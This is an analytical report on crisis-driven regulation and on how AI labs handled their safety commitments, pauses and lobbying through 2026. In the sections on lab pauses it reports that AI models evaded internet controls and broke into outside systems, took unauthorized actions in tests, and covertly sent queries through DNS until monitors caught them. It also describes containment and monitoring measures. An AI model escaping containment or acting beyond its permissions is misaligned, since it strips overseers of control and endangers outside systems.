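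Banner calls the link between falling prices and new regulation a trend, not a rule. His notes list six periods of falling prices in eighteenth-century England, and Parliament considered new regulation in or around all of them except 1758 to 1762. The Bubble Act, the most famous law of the period, also fits the trend badly because Parliament passed it in June 1720, months before South Sea Company shares collapsed. The act restricted the formation of new companies, and the South Sea Company supported it because it wanted less competition.

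The pattern extends beyond Britain and America. Hail's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* describes a study of more than 2,000 corporate scandals in 26 countries since 1800. Scandals tended to precede regulation, but also to follow it. Hail thinks this casts doubt on how well the rules work, though new rules may instead expose misconduct that was already happening.

### Whether lawmaking in a crisis works

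The American law professors Roberta Romano and John Coffee agree that major financial reform usually follows a crisis, but they worry about opposite mistakes. Romano fears that legislators in a hurry will adopt bad proposals because those proposals are already available. In 1921, for example, Congress regulated trading in grain futures after farm prices collapsed. Prices had fallen mainly because more grain reached the market after the First World War, but farmers blamed speculators. The farm crisis continued for years after the law passed.

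Romano makes a similar complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley, arguing that Congress ignored research available in 2002 that suggested the act's corporate governance rules would do little for investors. The act also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. In one survey, companies with over $5 billion of revenue expected to pay an average of $2.9 million in outside costs to meet its rules on internal controls, or about 0.06% of revenue. Companies with under $25 million of revenue expected to pay $222,200, or about 0.9%, though only ten of them replied. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that the act was hastily made but argues that it seems to have improved how companies were run.

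Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, worries more about getting no reform at all. If a rule saved 100 million people $20 each and cost ten banks $150 million each, the public would gain $500 million more than the banks lost. But nobody would spend more than $20 to support the rule, while each bank could sensibly spend millions to stop it. A crisis makes people angry enough to organize, or gives a politician a reason to organize them. Once the public loses interest, the banks regain their advantage, and the law is weakly enforced and then partly repealed.

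On this account, reformers have to pass laws quickly and accept some mistakes. Coffee argues that flaws in crisis laws usually don't last, because the industry soon gets them removed. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley gives his claim some support. Its auditing requirements were too expensive for small companies, and regulators and Congress relaxed them in 2006 and 2012.

Romano thinks crisis laws are much harder to undo, because a bill to repeal one can fail at many stages in Congress. Companies may also stop wanting repeal once they have paid to comply. In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that regulation acted as "a bit of a moat around our business". The largest AI labs might likewise come to defend an expensive testing rule that kept out newcomers.

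Dodd-Frank's history partly supports both accounts. Most of the statute survived, but several parts that depended on regulators came late, in a weaker form, or not at all. AI legislation should therefore put the most important requirements in the statute itself. If Congress left an agency to decide later which models needed testing, the labs would have years to influence the decision after the public had stopped paying attention.

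Some protections also last longer than others. Coffee says that nobody could have proposed weaker rules for investment funds just after Bernard Madoff's fraud, but few voters cared about the size at which a bank should face extra supervision. He calls the prevention of systemic risk (the danger that one firm's failure will bring down many others) "a political orphan" because even investors' usual representatives may prefer easier lending. Catastrophic AI risk is also abstract, and most of the people it threatens don't belong to any group that lobbies about it.

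Erosion isn't inevitable, however. *After Dodd-Frank* found that small advocacy groups mattered a good deal while regulators were carrying out the act, contrary to what a simple theory of business power would predict. Coffee also saw no comparable retreat in Europe by 2018. He suggests this is because one party can take control of the US Congress and reverse its rival's reforms, whereas no party can do that across the European Union. But party rivalry can't explain every retreat. Democrats sponsored the 1980 law that weakened the Glass-Steagall Act, the New Deal's separation of ordinary banking from the securities business, and a Democratic president signed it, as *Upending the New Deal Regulatory Regime* notes. In Canada, securities enforcement increased after the 2008 crisis and then declined, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2018).

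Romano recommends that crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them, so that legislators have to reconsider them with better information. Expiry dates are attractive for AI because a safety test can become useless within a year or two. But if Coffee is right, the vote on renewal would come just when the industry had recovered its influence. Congress could instead require a regular review while keeping the old rules in force until it agreed on new ones.

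### Whom the laws protected

| Law | Time since the trigger | Whom it mainly protected | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | Three years after Insull's collapse | Shareholders and electricity customers | Congress repealed it in 2005 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Five weeks after WorldCom's admission | Shareholders | Lighter rules for smaller companies |
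| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 22 months after Lehman's failure | Borrowers, bank customers and taxpayers | Lighter rules for mid-sized banks |

These laws mostly support the idea that financial crashes lead to protection for people who lost money, while protection from physical harm usually follows accidents. The laws protected customers and taxpayers as well as investors and savers. But none of them did much for people who might be injured by a company they had no dealings with.

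The 1930s offer a better test, because the crash was so severe and Congress was so willing to regulate business. Supporters of stricter drug laws introduced a bill in 1933, but it stalled. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. Even during the New Deal, public anger at business had not been enough to pass this safety law before the deaths. The railway and nuclear cases followed a similar course, though in both, campaigners or regulators also made progress without a new disaster.

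In the same decade, however, Congress also passed laws that were not meant for people who had lost money on shares. It created Social Security in 1935 and restricted child labor in 1938. The Depression had put millions out of work, which made many more problems seem urgent. An AI bust that hurt only shareholders and lenders would probably lead to narrower laws than one that caused mass unemployment.

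Laws passed after a crash can also include unrelated provisions. Dodd-Frank, passed after the banking crisis, required companies to disclose their use of "conflict minerals", whose sale can finance armed groups in central Africa. After Enron's collapse, Congress also passed a campaign finance bill that had been stuck for some time. Romano calls this opportunistic, since Enron's political donations had not caused its failure. Safety advocates could similarly try to add model testing to a bill about data center debt.

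The conflict minerals rule shows that this can work, but also that it can be difficult. The rule required disclosure but didn't ban the minerals. The SEC adopted it a year late, by three votes to two, after industry estimates put the cost at $9 billion to $16 billion. A testing requirement for AI would probably be at least as controversial, and it would lose much of its value if Congress reduced it to a disclosure rule.

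The result would also depend on who held power. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* found that financial laws passed after crises tended to come from more liberal Congresses and to follow heavier media coverage of banking. The main securities laws passed only after Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than three years after the stock market crash. If an AI bust came early in the term of a government opposed to regulation, the public might lose interest before the next election.

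### Crashes without laws, and laws without crashes

The three cases are a biased sample, because each is well known partly for the law that followed. In October 1987 the American stock market had its largest one-day fall up to then. The SEC had sought power over financial derivatives for years and used the crash to ask again, but Congress refused. Romano notes that no corporate scandal coincided with the 1987 crash, but that none accompanied the 1921 law either. Congress passed no major banking law in the two years after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Odlyzko writes that the British railway crash of 1867, in which the government refused to intervene, is almost unknown to modern historians.

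Many financial laws also pass in ordinary times. Romano examined 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010 and counted ten that Congress passed during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end, and 15 that it passed at other times. These crisis periods covered 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed about one such law every two years during them and one every four years otherwise.

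All three crises led to at least one law, but if Congress had passed banking laws at random at its ordinary rate, each of the three periods would still have included at least one about 45% of the time. The higher rate of lawmaking in those periods is better evidence that crises matter, as is Romano's finding that crisis laws contained more regulation and led to more of it afterward.

Financial crises seem to explain securities laws well but banking laws far less well, according to *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022), which advises banking reformers not to wait for a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections, a pandemic and the merger of two large financial companies could also prompt Congress to act.

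Some laws passed in good times loosen the rules on an industry, and others add to them. In 1999, near the peak of the dot-com boom, Congress let banks and securities firms combine again. But in 1968, during another long expansion, it passed the Truth in Lending Act, which made lenders tell borrowers the full cost of a loan.

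## What AI labs did with their safety commitments as their obligations grew

By December 2026 the AI industry had not gone through a crash like WorldCom's or Lehman's, so the labs' record covers only a boom, when their bills were growing but they could still raise money. During those years Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened some written safety commitments. In 2026 both also delayed valuable work because of safety concerns, sometimes when no commitment required it. Competition explains most of the weakening better than debt does, and new evidence of danger explains most of the delays.

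| Date | Event | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | Fear of future dangers |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens an exception for careless competitors | Competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a similar exception | Competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause | Competition, perhaps with rising compute bills |
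| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts a model that is unusually good at hacking | New evidence of danger |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework to match new laws | Government pressure |
| July to October 2026 | Both labs pause some training | New evidence of danger |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Unclear |

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework from any company for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause training and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

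Anthropic's promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

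Some early changes were minor. Anthropic keeps a public log of them, in which it admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the permitted gap between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to stop. Not every change loosened the policy, since Anthropic had also added new capability thresholds that March.

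Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026. It removed the language that implied it would pause development, and divided its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic moved protection against governments stealing its models to this second list. It will adopt the measures on that list if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

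In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. The Risk Reports explain why it went ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

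Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that if it paused while others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it. Other critics they cite argue that the original promise was stronger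 than Anthropic now suggests.

The first reason Anthropic gave fits the race model, in which a lab cuts safety because a rival might otherwise win. Its stated reason isn't decisive evidence, since no company would want to announce that it had dropped a safety promise to pay its bills. But Anthropic's cash flow was positive at the time, so the argument about labs close to default doesn't apply. The argument about take-or-pay contracts might apply, since it also covers financially healthy labs.

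The timing is more awkward for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy two weeks after assessing its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. On February 10, it concluded that the model could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The old policy required Anthropic to explain, if a model crossed this threshold, how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that obligation and kept only a higher threshold, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

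Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6. But a promise does little to restrain a company that can drop it just before it applies, whether the reason is debt or competition.

### Mythos, and caution without a commitment

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier models, and decided not to release it generally. Instead, it gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

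The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Hacking had never been one of its formal categories, only a capability that Anthropic was assessing, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed even that reference. Two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic gave up sales to avoid a danger that the policy no longer mentioned, so the written policy is a poor guide to what the company will do.

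New evidence of danger is the simplest explanation for the restriction, since debt and competition both gave Anthropic reasons to sell the model to everyone. But Anthropic may have given up less revenue than it seems. Compute was scarce, so it might have struggled to meet demand for such a large advance. It also soon released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

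### OpenAI's framework and its first pause

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from December 2023. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

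The first serious test came in the summer of 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, would have Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its framework required it to.

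OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and many other projects involving Astra could not resume until they met stricter security rules. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

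According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model soon afterward with stronger safeguards. OpenAI appears to have followed its written commitment in this case despite intense competition and rapid cash burn, though the delay was short and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

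### Why both labs paused

Anthropic paused some training for several weeks too. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it had reached the live internet. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April.

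New evidence of danger again explains the timing best, because each pause followed an incident. But the labs were also under other pressures. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Skilled researchers can leave for a competitor, so a lab has a commercial reason to listen to them.

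Both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an accident just before the sale could have cost them far more than a few weeks of training. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a company with valuable future business will protect its reputation. Nolan suggests the two labs were competing to look more safety-conscious, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

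OpenAI paused some of its work again on September 20, after a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. The company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the task after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

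Public pressure may have influenced this decision, but the escape itself explains the pause better than government pressure does. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt hours after it disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. But if the pause began on September 20, as OpenAI later reported, it came before that disclosure. Government pressure was also mixed, since lawmakers were asking labs to slow down while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

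Government influence is clearest in the labs' compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May that explains how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance document. These laws might make it harder for a lab to abandon its own rules quietly.

### The new review steps at OpenAI

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody can yet make such an argument as rigorously for an AI model.

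OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now reviews the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. It may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

During research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet and relies mainly on containment, because it doesn't yet trust their training to prevent harm. It can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. When staff begin using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on monitoring. After release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users.

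OpenAI added a rule that could make it pause in the same year that Anthropic removed one. Both faced the same competitors, but OpenAI was spending more cash than it took in, while Anthropic's cash flow was positive for much of the year. If a shortage of money were the main reason labs weaken their commitments, OpenAI should have weakened its own. The comparison is modest evidence at most against the debt argument, because it involves only two companies and OpenAI had just suffered a humiliating failure. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its evidence satisfies the new rule.

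### Companies with other sources of cash

Google, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta could pay for AI from their large advertising businesses, at least until their 2026 spending, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, depended on investors and lenders before it became part of SpaceX, his rocket company.

All three have safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published one after a 2024 summit of governments in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature these policies share. Meta's February 2025 framework, for example, includes stopping development of a model that reaches the framework's highest risk level.

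The companies did not always publish safety information on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that summarizes a model's tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the promises it made at Seoul. That year xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without publishing a model card until late August.

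On this evidence, a rich company and one that needed outside money, xAI, both fell short of their safety commitments, which fits the rivalry argument. xAI fell further short, which fits the debt argument, but its younger age and different management could also explain the gap. Missing documents are also only a rough guide to whether a company tested its models properly.

The pauses of 2026 also don't fit the simple argument that debt makes labs less willing to slow down. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause in September, Nolan described it as the second of the leading labs to do so, after OpenAI. The two labs with the largest known compute contracts had announced pauses before their richer competitors. Google and Meta weren't necessarily less careful. They may have had no comparable incident, and a company that builds its own data centers can slow down without telling anyone.

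### What going public changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Public shareholders usually want growth, but Anthropic gave them little formal power. According to Anthropic's registration statement, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

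Outside shareholders would therefore lose the vote even if all of them demanded an early release. Anthropic's "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares, which limits how much any supplier among them could influence a safety decision as a shareholder. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since April 2026, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

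This structure doesn't protect the company from compute bills, and shareholders who can't win a vote can still sell. If Anthropic needed $50 billion and its share price had fallen by 20%, it would have to issue 25% more shares than before the drop to raise the money. A public company also faces pressure to meet a new target every quarter, and Madsen's study of airlines found more accidents when profits were close to the company's target.

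Selling shares also exposed Anthropic to lawsuits. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a serious falsehood or left out something important. Suppose a lab described certain safety tests as routine and then sold $60 billion of shares. If the shares fell 10% below the offering price when investors learned that the lab had been skipping those tests, buyers could claim up to $6 billion.

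Shareholders might therefore be able to recover money if Anthropic misled them about the Responsible Scaling Policy. But the company can reduce this risk by warning that it may change the policy, which is much cheaper than following it. The law also compensates only people who bought shares, not those a dangerous model might injure.

The duty to disclose may have made Anthropic more open. Just before the listing, it announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This lends some support to its claim that a less strict policy makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, though, the admission required little of the company, because version 3.0 of the policy commits it only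 to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

Anthropic has reported progress on some of those goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target.

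### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

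The delay fits several explanations. The debt argument predicts that a lab will be more careful after raising money from shareholders, and Anthropic had just raised tens of billions of dollars that way. But both labs had paused training in the summer, before Anthropic had that money. The race model predicts that a lab with a clear lead can be more cautious, and Anthropic had written the same condition into version 3.0. Amodei himself attributes the delay to the speed of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI would be neither possible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to build it safely.

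Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices rise for many reasons, and buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful. Still, the rise would have reassured an executive who feared that any delay would alarm shareholders.

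### What a pause costs

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has not published a schedule of its compute bills, but Anthropic's can serve as a rough guide. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over 12 months, or about $2.1 billion for every 11 days. A lab would waste that much during an 11-day pause only if every chip it rented sat idle.

OpenAI stopped only some of its training and evaluation, and customers kept using its released models. If the paused work needed a third of the lab's capacity and the lab found another use for half of that, the waste would be about $360 million, or 0.5% of the year's bills. OpenAI probably had other uses for the chips. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

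By the same calculation, Anthropic's six-week delay could have wasted at most about $8.1 billion, and probably far less, because the company was short of compute too.

Permanent safeguards can cost more than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. At that rate, a lab that monitors $10 billion of compute use a year would spend about $2 billion a year on monitoring, which is close to the highest estimate for the 11-day pause. This spending is better evidence of a lab's priorities than a pause, because it continues after the public has forgotten the incident.

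Long pauses cost more per day than short ones. If a lab's next model would earn $3 billion a month, an 11-day delay would cost about $1.1 billion in lost sales, and a six-month delay would cost $18 billion. But after two months, customers might also start leaving for better models elsewhere. If the lab lost customers worth $1 billion a month with each further month of delay, those losses would add up to $10 billion by the end of the sixth month. The six-month delay would then cost $28 billion, about 25 times as much as the 11-day delay, though it is less than 17 times as long.

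Labs also choose when to pause and resume, so the pauses they announce are probably ones they can afford. None of the pauses in 2026 appears to have forced a lab to choose between finishing its safety work and paying a supplier. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon.

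## AI lobbying, public support and law during the build-out

A lab can drop its own voluntary promises, but it has to persuade politicians if it wants to avoid a law. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on politics in 2025 and 2026, though they didn't all back the same side. Meanwhile, the AI boom became so important to the American economy that the president personally intervened when the boom's main supplier was in trouble.

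### Why a lab might want rules

An established company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a testing law costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million of revenue would spend half. The lab might gain overall if the startup left the market and its customers switched to the lab.

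The calculation changes if the rule delays releases. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a lab $1 billion if it paid only for the computing capacity it used, and $3 billion if it had to pay for capacity that sat idle. If the rule also brought the lab $2 billion of extra profit by driving away smaller competitors, the lab would gain $1 billion overall in the first case and lose $1 billion in the second. A lab with idle capacity under take-or-pay contracts should therefore resist rules that slow it down, even if it welcomes paperwork that its rivals can't afford.

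This suggests that heavy investment would affect which rules labs fight, and not simply make them for or against regulation.

### Money on both sides

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, Nvidia nearly $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Meta also had an interest in social media laws, and Nvidia had a strong interest in selling chips to China.

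The election groups had far more money. Here are the largest sums known by February 2026, early in the midterm campaign:

| Group | Main backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light federal rules in place of state ones |
| Meta's own groups | Meta | $65 million | State politicians friendly to AI |
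| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million | Politicians who support AI safeguards |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Anthropic and Brockman therefore donated to opposing sides, though Brockman gave as an individual and OpenAI itself did not fund Leading the Future.

The companies' debts and other financial commitments do not easily explain this split. OpenAI and Anthropic each have compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, yet Anthropic spent money supporting candidates who wanted stricter rules. Meta could draw on its advertising business and still gave more than three times as much as Anthropic to the other side. Andreessen Horowitz fits the theory of rivals' costs better, because it invests in many startups that would find compliance expensive.

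### State laws and the attempt to override them

SB 1047, California's first major attempt to regulate frontier models, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

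Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required little change from it and made its large competitors publish one too. This explains the endorsement better than a wish to raise rivals' costs does, because the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most startups. In the race model, a rule that binds every leading lab lets each of them be careful without falling behind.

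SB 53 also does little to delay a release. A lab chooses what its own framework requires, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic's compute bills for the coming year come to every seven and a half minutes. A lab that broke the law would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the bill closer to California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours.

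The industry also asked Washington to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to one, so the industry's large investment had not secured it a Senate majority, even in a Congress that favored business. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remained in force unless a court or Congress blocked them.

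In the months before Anthropic's listing, Trump was considering an order that could have required labs to share new models with the government before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would not require a license for organizations that evaluate models. The government could block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws.

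Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

The draft is close to what one would expect from the idle-capacity argument. It includes outside evaluation, which is a small burden for a large lab, but makes it hard for anyone to stop a release. A court might not find a danger imminent until the model was already in use, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant needs permission before starting it.

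But other motives could have led to the same draft. Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon that year and might not have wanted to give officials an easy way to block its products. It might also have thought that Congress would pass only a modest bill. One month later, Anthropic delayed its next model, which a company determined to avoid delay above all else would not have done.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, accepted the largest AI companies' calls for regulation as sincere and welcomed them. He also praised a proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies, and argued that the law should require all of them to have monitors. Without such a law, a company that admits a monitor voluntarily can also remove the monitor.

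### Investment as an argument against rules

Opponents of AI rules often cited the build-out as a reason against them. In November 2025 Trump wrote that investment in AI was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened this growth. He called for a single federal standard.

Jacobides (2026) observes in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used the race with China to argue both for light regulation in the United States and for permission to sell Nvidia's chips in China. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, since the chips would help China compete, but both policies would let Nvidia sell more.

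European companies, by contrast, worried about having too little investment. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI lab Mistral, asked the European Union to postpone parts of its AI Act by two years to protect Europe's competitiveness. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

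The proposal left in place the main safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The European delay mostly affected other rules, so it is weak evidence that investment defeated frontier safety rules.

These appeals to growth don't depend on sunk costs. A politician who wants more data centers next year would make the same argument if nobody had built any yet. But past spending also creates a large group of people who would lose money if the boom ended, which gives them a reason to want government help as well as lighter rules.

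### OpenAI's backstop remarks

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that a government guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could help finance AI chips. Such a guarantee would let companies borrow more cheaply, because lenders would expect the government to pay if the borrower couldn't.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the federal government would not bail out AI labs, because others would replace any that failed.

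OpenAI did want other public support. A few days before Friar's remarks, it had sent the White House a letter asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. Unlike a tax credit, a guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the project fails. But a guarantee is more dangerous for safety because, like deposit insurance, it gives lenders less reason to care what the borrower does with their money.

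### Nvidia's crisis in November 2026

A year later the industry's private backstop was in doubt. Nvidia had become the "central bank of AI", as *The AI industry's favorite lender is back in business* (Nolan, 2026) calls it. By the end of July it had put nearly $50 billion into labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and pledged $170 billion of its own credit to help AI companies borrow. For example, it had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, couldn't sell. Lenders such as Blackstone charge neoclouds less interest because of these written promises, according to *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (Gioino, 2026).

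CoreWeave was in difficulty well before Nvidia was. The bonds it sold in June yielded 9.675% at the time and about 15% in October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield is the return a new buyer would demand. If CoreWeave had to replace all of its $35.6 billion of debt at a rate 5.3 percentage points higher, it would owe an extra $1.9 billion a year in interest.

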